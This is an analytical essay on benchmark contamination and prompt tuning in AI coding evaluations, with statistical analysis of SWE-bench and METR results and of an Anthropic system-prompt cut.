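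When Anthropic put the flagged tasks back, the older models' pass rates fell while Mythos Preview's stayed about the same, so the flagged tasks were harder than the rest only for the older models. Anthropic concedes that this is consistent with Mythos Preview having memorised some difficult fixes. A more capable model might also have solved them fairly.

The screen can only catch memorization that shows in the finished code. GPT-5.2 had information about a parameter called `edit_only` from a later version of Django, and a model could use such information to write a patch that looks nothing like the original. The screen also can't detect practice on similar tasks. Because it compares two Claude models, memorization that inflates both scores equally doesn't change the gap between them. The screen is therefore decent evidence about the change from one model to the next, but weaker evidence about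 whether 93.9% reflects real ability.

The security vendor Endor Labs found more memorisation in a later model, Fable 5. It ran the model on 200 coding tasks and confirmed cheating on 38 (19%). Almost all of the cheating was recall of the original projects' fixes from training data, which Endor Labs says no instruction in the prompt can prevent. Endor Labs used a different method and different tasks, chosen to test whether models write secure code, so its 19% does not correct Anthropic's 8% to 15%. But it does suggest that recall is still common enough to matter.

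### The dispute over disclosure

Heiner accuses Anthropic of reporting a SWE-bench score for Opus 4.8 without disclosing contamination that Surge had found. Heiner says that when Surge gave Opus the beginning of a SWE-bench Verified task, the model reproduced the rest word for word, and that it could also reproduce answers.

The accusation is partly right. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 gives SWE-bench scores of 88.6% on Verified and 69.2% on Pro, and refers readers to the Mythos Preview card for the memorisation screen. Anthropic disclosed in that earlier card that it saw signs of memorisation on these benchmarks, so it did not hide the problem altogether. But the earlier screen contains no results for Opus 4.8, so readers can't tell how much of that model's score might come from memory, which Heiner says buyers need to know.

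The omission matters more for Opus 4.8 than it would have for Mythos Preview, because its improvement was much smaller. Opus 4.8 beat Opus 4.7 by only 1.0 point on Verified and 4.9 points on Pro. Removing flagged tasks may have reduced Mythos Preview's lead by 3.5 points. The same reduction would eliminate Opus 4.8's lead on Verified and shrink its lead on Pro to 1.4 points.

Anthropic's later cards offer less evidence on this point. The SWE-bench section of the Opus 5 card reports 96.0% on Verified and does not mention a memorisation screen. In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic described SWE-bench Pro as having "no public ground-truth leakage", but in the Opus 5 card it changed "no" to "reduced". In the Fable 5.1 card, it dropped both the phrase and the Verified score, and again mentioned no screen in the SWE-bench section, though it warned elsewhere that the model's training data may include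 some of the source material for a mathematics benchmark. The detailed public evidence that memorisation explains little of Anthropic's progress therefore concerns a model from April 2026, and the company's highest SWE-bench scores came later.

### Longer tasks from an outside evaluator

METR measures progress on a different scale, the length of the tasks that models can complete. It times skilled people on each task, runs the models on the same tasks, and fits a curve to each model's results:

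$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time the task takes a person, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, $h$, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

METR's older tasks were becoming too easy for the newest models, and in January METR (2026) acknowledged that even its updated collection had relatively few tasks that were too hard for them. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported results that include new, much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months on METR's original plot, and the updated plot shows some capabilities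 still improving exponentially.

Progress did not slow sharply when METR introduced harder tasks, which suggests that earlier models had not merely fitted the old ones. METR is also a non-profit with no model to sell. However, the continued gains came on tasks with answers that a computer can check, the kind of work labs train for most heavily.

The models did worse on tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The gains METR measured are hard to explain as memorised answers, but they may not extend equally to work that is hard to mark.

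The trend is also more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human times. METR bases these times only on successful attempts, sometimes very few, and estimates the times for tasks nobody finished. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

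Under the formula, if METR had overestimated every human time by a factor of two, every model's horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but horizons would still double at the same rate. An error that grows with task length would be more damaging. For example, METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are for a typical expert. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

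*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) disputes both the level and the trend of METR's time horizons, using figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, horizons based on METR's chart were 33 times longer than the one Naam derives from OpenAI's internal work and 41 times longer than Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the chart's trend.

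One weakness of Naam's comparison is that the long horizons are estimated from Epoch's capabilities index rather than measured by METR. The mix of work may also have changed, since researchers tend to hand over harder jobs as agents improve. Still, a 33-fold difference is too large to dismiss, and it suggests that results on tidy test tasks greatly overstate how long agents can work alone on messy ones.

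### Would the maintainers merge it?

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* used SWE-bench itself to examine how test tasks differ from real work. METR asked four active maintainers, from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, to review 296 patches as if deciding whether to merge them. The patches came from AI agents dating from mid-2024 to late 2025. When maintainers rejected a patch, they said whether it failed to fix the issue, broke other code or was poorly written.

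Maintainers can be inconsistent or strict, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by 68%, so an agent with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The adjusted acceptance rate averaged about 24 points below the SWE-bench score. METR does not present this shortfall as a fundamental limit on what the agents can do, because they had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally get comments and revise the patch. But anyone who reads a SWE-bench score as the share of bugs an agent can fix unaided to a professional standard will be far too optimistic.

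The study's findings on the trend are more favorable. Maintainers also accepted a larger share of patches from newer agents, though the acceptance rate rose by 9.6 percentage points a year less than SWE-bench scores did. METR considers this difference only suggestive, and it need not mean that newer agents are more overfitted. If maintainers always accepted half of the passing patches, a rise from 40% to 80% on SWE-bench would go with a rise from 20% to 40% in acceptable patches. The second increase is smaller in points, but both rates double.

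Models from 2026 still write code that passes tests but falls short of professional standards. On the refactoring tasks in SWE Atlas, Raghavendra and colleagues found that every model would have passed 60% to 80% of the tasks if only the tests counted. Pass rates on the essential quality checks, such as whether the agent had removed the old code, were about 15 to 40 points lower. The quality checks also separated the models more clearly, so a score based on tests alone would have understated the gap between the weaker models and the best ones.

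## The argument from cutting the prompt

The evidence so far comes from changing the tasks or comparing one model with another. In mid-2026 Anthropic changed the scaffold instead, removing most of the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude Code sends to the model, for its newest models. Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team announced the cut on 1 July in a conference talk, *Field Guide to Fable* (2026). Later that month he reported in Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) that the company had removed over 80% of the prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5 "with no measurable loss on our coding evaluations".

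This looks like evidence against benchmaxxing. If the scores had come from a prompt fitted to the tests, they should have dropped when most of the prompt was removed.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic's explanation is that it had been over-constraining the model. When the team read records of colleagues using Claude Code, it found conflicting instructions within a single request, such as one to leave documentation "as appropriate" and another that read "DO NOT add comments". Claude could usually work out what the user wanted, but it had to think harder to do so.

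The old prompt told Claude to write no comments by default, to keep any comment to "one short line max", and to create no planning documents unless the user asked for them. Anthropic knew that this was wrong for some users and some complicated code, but kept the rule because older models often wrote incorrect comments without it. The new prompt tells Claude to write code that reads like the code around it and to "match its comment density, naming, and idiom".

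The new rule could help on SWE-bench, where following a project's naming habits makes it easier to guess a function name that the hidden tests require. Matching the surrounding code is also ordinary good practice, so the rule is not evidence that Anthropic tuned the prompt to the test. But even a short prompt can contain advice that helps on a benchmark.

Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, interviewed Shihipar and his colleague Cat Wu about the cut. Wu gave the example of a rule that Claude should always verify changes to a program's user interface. That is excessive when the change only replaces some text, so under the new wording, Claude should run the program after larger changes. Wu doubted that even this was right, since it doesn't define a large change.

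The team also deleted examples, because newer models stuck too closely to them. Anthropic now prefers to make a tool's use clear from its design. The to-do list tool, for instance, accepts only the statuses "pending", "in_progress" and "completed", which gives the model a good idea of how to use it.

The cut was not a clean ablation, an experiment that removes one component and leaves everything else alone, because Anthropic moved some of the text elsewhere. It put its guidance on code review and verification into skills, which are sets of instructions that the agent loads when it needs them. An agent that loads the verification skill during a test still gets advice on verification, but later than before. The old system prompt also repeated some instructions that were already in the tools' own descriptions. Anthropic deleted this repetition and put the instructions for using tools in the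 descriptions. The agent has to search for the full descriptions of some tools before using them.

Claude Code now has different prompts for different models. Opus 4.8 also gets a short one, while older and smaller models keep the full version. Anthropic hasn't published scores for the older and smaller models with the short prompt. If those models did much worse with it while the newest models did not, that would be good evidence that the newest models depend less on instructions.

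Earlier changes were much smaller. According to *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025), the prompt shrank from 188 lines to 169 when Anthropic introduced Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. Some quick fixes from the old prompt seemed to have become part of the model's own behaviour, presumably through training.

### How large the cut was

Wu called the change an "80% token decrease". A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Anthropic didn't publish the token counts, but outsiders can capture the text that Claude Code sends. Product Compass' newsletter article *Claude Fable 5 Prompting* reports word counts from such a capture. On Opus, the prompt went from 2,686 words to 830 with memory on (a 69% cut) and to 514 with memory off (an 81% cut). Memory lets Claude save notes for later sessions, and it adds its own instructions to the prompt.

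The official figure is closer to the count with memory off, so Anthropic may have left the memory instructions out of its calculation. But Product Compass gives only one starting figure, 2,686 words, and if that included the same memory instructions, the cut without them would be about 78%. The cuts would be smaller, 60% and 75%, if measured from the 2,094-word full prompt that Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 still get.

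Measuring in tokens instead of words probably explains little of the difference. For a 69% cut in words to be an 80% cut in tokens, the deleted text would need about 1.8 times as many tokens per word as the remaining text, which is a lot for two sets of English instructions.

The prompt also has no fixed form. The software company Piebald extracts its text from each release and publishes it in *Claude Code System Prompts* (2026). By June 2026 the collection contained more than 500 pieces of text, including tool descriptions and prompts for helper agents, and its changelog covered 216 versions. Claude Code adds many of these pieces only under certain settings, so any percentage for the cut depends on the settings and on which pieces someone counts. The cut was clearly large, but "over 80%" doesn't apply to every prompt the newest models receive.

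### OpenAI's leaner prompts

OpenAI's result is more striking in one respect, because its scores went up. *Using GPT-5.6*, the company's guide for developers, reports that leaner system prompts improved scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of its internal coding-agent runs, while reducing total tokens by 41–66% and cost by 33–67%. Willison noticed the similarity to Anthropic's advice and quoted the figures alongside the interview.

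The improvement is hard to interpret because OpenAI doesn't say whether it is measured in percentage points or relative to the old score. A score of 60% would rise to 70–75% in the first case and 66–69% in the second. OpenAI also doesn't report the number of runs or describe the tasks or the deleted instructions. It calls the ranges "directional" and tells developers to check the effect on their own work.

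Its advice on cutting prompts is more careful than the figures. It advises developers to start from a prompt that works, remove one group of instructions, examples or tools at a time, and rerun the same evaluations. This series of ablations would show which instructions matter, whereas a single large cut shows only their combined effect, in which a helpful instruction and a harmful one could cancel out.

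OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* had already warned that older prompts often specify the process in too much detail because earlier models needed more help. With a newer model, this detail can add noise and "narrow the model's search space". Product Compass describes a similar experience with Fable 5, which reviewed 166 of the writer's instruction files and picked out rules meant for weaker models. The writer reports that deleting these rules improved the results, but gives no scores.

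If OpenAI's old instructions had been raising GPT-5.6's scores on these evaluations, deleting them should have lowered the scores. The scores rose instead, which suggests that the instructions were not helping the model. Someone could still have fitted them to a test earlier, since an instruction that raised an older model's score could lower a newer one's.

### From the result to the argument

Anthropic doesn't claim that the cut refutes benchmaxxing. Its post is about writing better prompts, and The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* covered the announcement in the same way. Shihipar came closest in his July talk, when he said models are "grown, not designed" and that Anthropic's staff don't wake up and decide they need 99% on SWE-bench. But he was introducing a different point, that the tools and prompts people give a model can hold it back. A few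 minutes later he mentioned the cut as an example of how models' needs change, without connecting it to the SWE-bench remark.

The case against benchmaxxing is therefore an inference that the result invites, and it can be set out like this:

1. If Claude's coding scores depended on instructions tuned to the tests, removing most of the system prompt would lower them.
2. Anthropic removed most of the system prompt, and the scores did not measurably fall.
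3. So the scores did not depend on instructions tuned to the tests.
4. If the scores did not depend on such instructions, they reflect ability that lies in the model.
5. So the scores reflect ability that lies in the model.

The measurement behind this is a difference between two scores:

$$\Delta = S(m, p_{\text{long}}) - S(m, p_{\text{short}})$$

Here $S(m, p)$ is the score of model $m$ with prompt $p$, with the tests and the rest of the scaffold held fixed. If the long prompt contained instructions that raised the score and the short one lacked them, $\Delta$ would be positive. Anthropic found no measurable positive difference, and in OpenAI's sample $\Delta$ was negative. Anthropic doesn't name its evaluations or say how small a loss those evaluations could have detected.

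The possibility of a tuned prompt deserves serious attention. Wu told Willison that the team checks prompt changes against a set of outside evaluations and an even larger internal set, starting with whether Claude makes the right decisions, fully fixes the bugs and passes all the tests. This is a sensible way to avoid making the product worse, but after more than a year of such edits, the prompt may have come to fit those evaluations by accident.

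But much of the old prompt was never likely to affect a coding score. *Claude Code System Prompt* (2025) reproduces a version captured that December. It begins by describing Claude Code as a command-line tool for software engineering, then sets out which security work Claude should refuse. Neither passage would normally affect the score on a benchmark that runs tests on a bug fix, and neither would the length of a comment. The verification rules are more relevant, because an agent that checks its work may catch a mistake before grading, but Anthropic reworded some of those rules and moved others into a skill.

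The new prompt also "took a bunch of evals to build", according to Shihipar, so the team had the chance to notice if deleting an instruction lowered the scores and to put it back. An instruction that helped on those evaluations would have been among the most likely to be kept.

Even if the scores don't depend on the prompt, they may not reflect ability, because a model can also have memorized fixes in its weights. Saying the ability is "in the model" is also too narrow. Shihipar's talk gave the example of asking which Pokémon have names ending in "aw". An ordinary chat model can't answer reliably, but Claude Code can download all the names and write a short program to filter them. Claude still had the tools for this after the cut, so the cut shows at most that the ability lies in the model and its tools together.

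### Dependence on one exact prompt

The argument is stronger when applied to how Anthropic trained the model than to how the team wrote the prompt. If a lab trains a coding agent on thousands of tasks and puts the same long prompt in front of every one, the agent might learn habits that work only when that prompt is present. SWE-Llama came to depend on its choice of input files in much the same way.

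A model that depended on its prompt in this way could score well in its maker's scaffold but perform worse with different instructions. This could happen even if no sentence in the prompt was tuned to a benchmark. The harmless opening line about a command-line tool might matter because it appeared so often in training. Removing most of the prompt would test this well, because it would take away many familiar cues at once, and the score should fall if the model depended on them.

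The unchanged scores are evidence against that kind of overfitting, but the strength of that evidence depends on whether the short prompt was new to the model. Wu said that the product and research teams work closely together, and Anthropic hasn't disclosed which prompts it used in training. If Opus 5 had been trained with the short prompt, its good score there would be weak evidence of how well it handles unfamiliar prompts.

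Vals AI, an outside evaluator, ran Opus 5 in a minimal scaffold and measured 97.0% on SWE-bench Verified, close to the 96.0% that Anthropic reported. A model that needed Claude Code's exact prompt should have scored much lower. But a model that had memorised the original fixes could use them in either scaffold, so the similar scores don't rule out memorisation.

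## What an unchanged score after a prompt cut can and cannot show

Cutting a system prompt doesn't change the model's weights. A model that has memorized Django's fix for the newline bug can still use it after the cut, and a model trained on thousands of similar bug reports keeps the benefit unless its learned behavior depends on the long prompt. The cut also doesn't change the test environment or the choice of which run to publish. It therefore directly tests for only one source of score inflation, a prompt tuned to the test, and would miss tuning in the tools or the control loop.

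Labs can also move tuning from the prompt into the model through training. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* suggests that this happened to some ordinary quick fixes in 2025. If an instruction raised a benchmark score, a lab could train the same behaviour into its next model, then delete the instruction without lowering the score.

### A worked example

Bayes' theorem shows how far the unchanged score should shift someone's beliefs. For each explanation $H_i$ of a high score,

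$$P(H_i \mid \text{score holds}) = \frac{P(\text{score holds} \mid H_i)\,P(H_i)}{\sum_j P(\text{score holds} \mid H_j)\,P(H_j)}$$

Suppose three explanations seem equally likely before the cut. The probabilities in the third column are made up for illustration. Those for ability and memory are 0.9 rather than 1 because a score might drop by chance or because the cut removed a useful instruction.

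| Explanation of the high score | Probability before the cut | Chance that the score holds | Probability after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ability | 33% | 0.9 | 47% |
| Test-tuned prompt | 33% | 0.1 | 5% |
| Memorised answers in the weights | 33% | 0.9 | 47% |

An unchanged score after the cut nearly rules out the prompt as the explanation for the score. It is also some evidence of real ability, raising its probability from 33% to 47%. But the probability of memorised answers rises by the same amount, because we would expect the score to hold under either explanation.

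Different starting beliefs don't change this. Someone who starts at 70% for ability, 10% for the prompt and 20% for memory ends at about 77%, 1% and 22%. Ability is 3.5 times as likely as memory both before and after the cut, so any reason for preferring ability to memory has to come from other evidence, such as Anthropic's screen for copied fixes.

The example is simplified, since all three can contribute to the same score. Its result depends heavily on the 0.1, which assumes that any tuned instructions were in the deleted text and that the evaluations would have caught their loss. If the score had a 50% chance of holding after the cut despite a tuned prompt, the probability for the prompt would still be 22%, with 39% for each of the other two.

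### What the deleted text was for

Much of the deleted text, such as the limits on comments and planning documents, was unlikely to affect a score. Anthropic says it wrote particularly strong rules for early versions of Claude Code to prevent worst cases such as deleting files. Removing rules like these would leave the score about the same whether or not someone had tuned the rest of the prompt. The cut was therefore a weak test even of prompt tuning, and 0.1 is probably too low.

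In one clear case, Anthropic did write prompt text for a benchmark. When it announced Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it reported 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified, using a simple scaffold with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In a methodology note, Anthropic disclosed a "minor prompt addition" that instructed the model to use tools "as much as possible, ideally more than 100 times" and to write its own tests before attempting the problem. Writing tests first is good practice anywhere, but aiming for 100 tool calls makes more sense on a benchmark, where no user is waiting for the answer or paying for each call.

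That instruction was part of the benchmark set-up, so a cut to Claude Code's own prompt wouldn't have removed it. Epoch AI also runs SWE-bench Verified with a fairly simple prompt, which contains descriptions of the issue, the repository, the token budget and the tools, and an instruction not to modify the tests. Epoch AI says this prompt is similar to those used for Anthropic's models. Some of the main public scores in dispute therefore never depended on Claude Code's long prompt, and shortening it provides little evidence about them.

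A high score from a two-tool scaffold can't owe much to an elaborate product prompt, so in a way it supports Anthropic's defenders more than the prompt cut does. The general worry about tuning is still reasonable, because Anthropic wrote in an article about the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet that outside developers had greatly improved performance by optimising the scaffold around the same model. The place to start looking for prompt tuning is the exact prompt behind the published score.

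### How small a loss the evaluations could detect

"No measurable loss" could mean that the score stayed the same, or that it fell by less than the evaluations could detect. Coding agents' scores vary enough between identical runs for this distinction to matter. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports ten runs of each set-up on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the set-up.

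On one Django task, two runs of the same model matched for the first 93 tokens and then diverged, even though the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks words, was set to zero. One run looked for the relevant code in a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed. The other searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the statistics for comparing two scores. If a model passes a share $p$ of $n$ tasks, the standard error of its score is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For two independent runs with about the same pass rate, 95% of chance differences fall within

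$$\text{margin}_{\text{unpaired}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 500 tasks and an 80% pass rate, the margin is about 5 points. A fall from 80% to 76% would be within it.

This formula treats each run as if it had drawn its own 500 tasks, so it includes the luck of getting an easier set. A prompt comparison can use the same tasks both times and remove that source of error. Miller recommends comparing the results task by task, which is called pairing. If a share $d$ of the tasks change between pass and fail, and chance is equally likely to move them in either direction, the margin becomes

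$$\text{margin}_{\text{paired}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

If 10% of the 500 tasks change outcome, the margin of error is about 2.8 points. For example, with the short prompt the model might fail 32 tasks it had passed before and pass 18 it had failed. That net loss of 14 tasks, or 2.8 points, is about the largest that chance alone would plausibly produce.

A 10% change rate is realistic even when nothing has been altered. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of agents that build websites, compared two configurations that were identical until after the first attempt at each task. On that first attempt, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) passed under one configuration and failed under the other. With another model the figure was 12.7%.

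Even the paired margin overstates how sensitive an evaluation is. If the short prompt truly lowered the score by 2.8 points, random variation would push the measured loss below the margin about half the time. Under the same assumptions, the true loss would have to be about 4 points for a single pair of runs to detect it 80% of the time.

Repeated runs make smaller differences detectable. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at a typical noise level, detecting a 2-point difference takes about nine runs of each set-up, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. Anthropic averaged ten trials for Sonnet 4.5's published score, so it can measure fairly small differences, but it hasn't said how many times it ran the long and short prompts.

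The noise also depends on the agent and the tasks. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) measured standard deviations ranging from 0.87 points for Claude Code on 200 Verified tasks to 4.00 points for another agent on 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks. These are rough estimates from three runs each, but they suggest that Claude Code's scores may vary less than most agents' scores.

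The formulas can also understate the uncertainty. They assume that tasks are independent, but nearly half of SWE-bench Verified's tasks come from Django. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn against such error bars when a test has fewer than a few hundred items, and DeepSWE has 113.

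Hardware differences could also hide a small loss from a prompt cut, for example if the short prompt ran with more memory than the long one. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* found that giving the same model up to five times as much memory raised its SWE-bench score by 1.54 points. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the score was 6 points higher under the most generous hardware limits than under the strictest. Anthropic recommends scepticism about leaderboard differences below 3 points unless the set-ups are documented and matched.

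Failing to find a difference between two prompts isn't enough to show that they are equally good. The usual method is to decide in advance the largest loss that wouldn't matter, then show that the whole range of plausible losses lies below it. If the measured difference is zero and the margin of error is 2.8 points, the data rule out a 5-point loss but not a 2-point one.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier method, by Kaplan, that combined such limits with two checks. One compares a model with itself to measure how much difference appears when nothing has changed. The other, a positive control, uses a change already known to have an effect to check whether the test can detect it. Anthropic published no limit and neither check for the prompt cut, though few readers would expect them in a blog post about writing prompts.

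These margins matter less for the broad question of benchmaxxing than for comparisons between neighbouring models. A hidden loss of 2 or 3 points can't explain much of a rise from 1.96% to over 90%, but it could matter a great deal when interpreting Opus 4.8's 1.0-point lead over Opus 4.7 on SWE-bench Verified.

### The length limit of April 2026

Three months before the announcement of the cut, Anthropic made a much smaller change to Claude Code's prompt that turned out to be a mistake. Opus 4.7 tended to write long answers, so the team added two sentences, 22 words in total, to limit text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail.

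According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, the change went through several weeks of internal testing, and the evaluations Anthropic ran showed no regressions. Anthropic released it with Opus 4.7 on 16 April. Users had already been complaining for weeks that Claude Code had got worse, mainly because one earlier change had lowered the default for how long Claude reasons and another had introduced a bug that kept deleting its earlier reasoning.

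While investigating, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt to measure each line's effect, this time with a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the length limit on 20 April and concluded that the limit had hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes.

Anthropic doesn't say whether the 3% drop is in percentage points or how many tasks the evaluation had. A team that checks many evaluations should also expect an occasional drop by chance, but this one appeared in both models, which makes chance less likely.

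The episode shows that a small change to the prompt can matter, even for a strong model. This makes the July result somewhat more informative, because cutting a prompt would reveal nothing if prompts had no effect on scores. But removing the April instruction helped because the instruction was harmful. In the larger cut, gains from removing harmful instructions could have masked losses from removing useful ones.

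The episode also shows that a team can choose evaluations in good faith and still miss a real loss. In April, before the broader tests, Anthropic could truthfully have reported "no measurable loss" from the length limit. Whether a loss is measurable depends on the evaluations as well as the prompt.

Anthropic responded by promising to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every prompt change and to do more line-by-line ablations. The July cut came after those promises, so Anthropic may well have tested it more thoroughly. But when Willison asked in July whether the team could be completely confident that a prompt change had improved the product, Cat Wu answered, "We don't have complete confidence". The team was still building evaluations of behaviour that annoys users, such as stopping after two of five steps to ask whether to continue.

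The length limit would also make a good positive control. Anthropic could put those 22 words back and run the evaluations it used for the July cut. If those evaluations showed the drop, the absence of a measured loss from the July cut would be more convincing.

### Crossing the prompt with new tasks

A better experiment would vary the tasks as well as the prompt. The same model would attempt both public tasks and held-out tasks, which it can't have seen, once with the long prompt and once with the short one. The results might look like this:

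| | Public tasks | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Long prompt | 80% | 60% |
| Short prompt | 80% | 60% |

Cutting the prompt doesn't change the score on either set of tasks, but the model scores 20 points lower on the held-out ones. An unchanged score on the public tasks therefore can't rule out overfitting, since someone who ran only those tasks would miss the gap.

The design can also identify a prompt that was tuned to the test. Suppose the short prompt lowered the public score to 70%. If the held-out score stayed at 60%, the deleted instructions had helped only on the public tasks, as we would expect if the prompt had been tuned to them. If the held-out score also fell by 10 points, to 50%, the instructions were probably good advice for fixing bugs. Without the held-out tasks, a drop in the public score would be as ambiguous as an unchanged score.

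The quantity to look at is the difference between the two prompt effects:

$$I = (S_{\text{long, public}} - S_{\text{short, public}}) - (S_{\text{long, held-out}} - S_{\text{short, held-out}})$$

In the table, $I$ is zero. It would be 10 points for the prompt that helped only on public tasks, and zero for the prompt that helped equally on both. With 500 tasks in each set, one run per prompt, and 10% of outcomes changing, the 95% margin of error on $I$ is about 3.9 points. Detecting a small amount of prompt tuning would therefore take repeated runs, although a 10-point effect should be easy to see.

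Anthropic may already have much of the data, because some of the internal tasks it uses to check prompt changes may never have been public. Reporting the internal and outside results separately would be a useful start, if Anthropic could confirm it hadn't used the internal tasks to train its models or tune the prompt.

A 20-point gap between scores of 80% and 60% on two sets of 500 tasks would be far too large to be due to chance, since the margin of error for the difference is about 5.5 points. But overfitting might not explain all of it, because the held-out tasks might be harder. If a model with no exposure to either set would score 12 points lower on the held-out tasks, only the other 8 points would need another explanation. The prompt comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from difficulty and how much from exposure, because a prompt effect of zero is compatible with any split.

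## Experiments that vary the scaffold while holding the model fixed

Anthropic's prompt cut changed one part of one scaffold, and the company didn't publish the scores behind it. In 2026 several research groups ran larger experiments and published the results. They ran the same model in entirely different scaffolds, or removed one scaffold component at a time. If coding scores depend heavily on tuned scaffolds, models should score much lower without them.

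Many researchers expect the scaffold to have a large effect. In their survey of agent design, *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) argue that the scaffold increasingly limits what agents can do, along with the model's raw reasoning power. Part of their evidence is that SWE-agent's redesigned tools substantially improved SWE-bench scores with the same model.

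### Three models in three scaffolds

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models on the 642 tasks of a repaired version of SWE-bench Pro. Each model attempted every task once in each of three scaffolds, with internet access blocked. mini-SWE-agent is deliberately minimal. It gives the model only a command line and stops any command still running after 30 seconds. The other two scaffolds, Pi and OpenCode, add separate tools for reading, searching and editing files.

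| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

GLM-5.3 showed no statistically significant differences between scaffolds, and Kimi K3 showed only one, a 1.7-point lead for OpenCode over Pi. Inkling was more sensitive to the scaffold, scoring 7.5 points lower in Pi than in OpenCode.

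Dan and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in outcomes each factor explains. The task accounted for 32% of the variance, the model for 2.7% and the scaffold for 0.3%. These percentages are easy to misread. When a share $p$ of all attempts succeed, the total variance of the pass-or-fail outcomes is $p(1-p)$, and the share that belongs to a factor such as the scaffold is

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{variance of the group averages}}{p(1-p)}$$

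Here $p$ is about 93.9%, so the total variance is about 0.057. The scaffolds averaged 94.3%, 92.2% and 95.2% across the three models. The variance of those averages is about 0.00016, or 0.3% of the total.

A factor can therefore explain very little variance and still change the score by several points. If one scaffold scored 90% and another 96%, the choice between them would explain only 1.4% of the variance, but most buyers would care about a 6-point difference. The 3-point range between the scaffold averages is a better guide to how much scaffolds matter than the 0.3% of variance they explain.

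The model explains a small share of the variance because the three models scored similarly. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 averaged within a point of each other, and Inkling was about 8 points behind. If the three had scored 95%, 60% and 25%, the model would explain 34% of the variance by the same formula, so the small share doesn't show that the choice of model hardly matters. Even in this narrow group, the model explained about nine times as much of the variance as the scaffold did.

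Differences between tasks account for 32% of the variance, because the number of combinations that failed a task ranged from almost none to most. Another 65%, nearly all of the rest, comes from individual attempts. That share includes both luck and any tendency of a model or scaffold to do better on particular tasks, which one attempt per combination can't separate.

Scores near 97% leave little room for a better scaffold to help, which might explain why the scaffolds look similar. But GLM-5.3 also solved 43 or 44 of the 51 hardest tasks in every scaffold. Token use differed more between scaffolds. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent.

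### Comparing a new scaffold with a rerun

A difference between two scaffolds means little unless it is larger than the difference between two runs of the same scaffold. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured both. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on SWE-bench Verified, without internet access, and repeated many of the runs unchanged.

On the 45 tasks that annotators expected to take an engineer more than an hour, changing the scaffold typically reversed 13% of outcomes, the same share as rerunning the same scaffold. Changing the model reversed 26%. The scaffolds also didn't seem to be better at particular tasks. When two scaffolds got different results on a task in both of two runs, the same scaffold succeeded both times about as often as chance would predict.

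No scaffold was best overall. Four of the models also attempted the roughly 445 easier tasks. Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across those four models (90% interval −0.9 to 1.2). The difference can still be larger for individual models, and Liu and Han could rule out differences above 5 points in only eight of the twelve comparisons.

The results for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash show that a single run can mislead. In the first run, the three scaffolds finished within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. When both runs were combined, the difference was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

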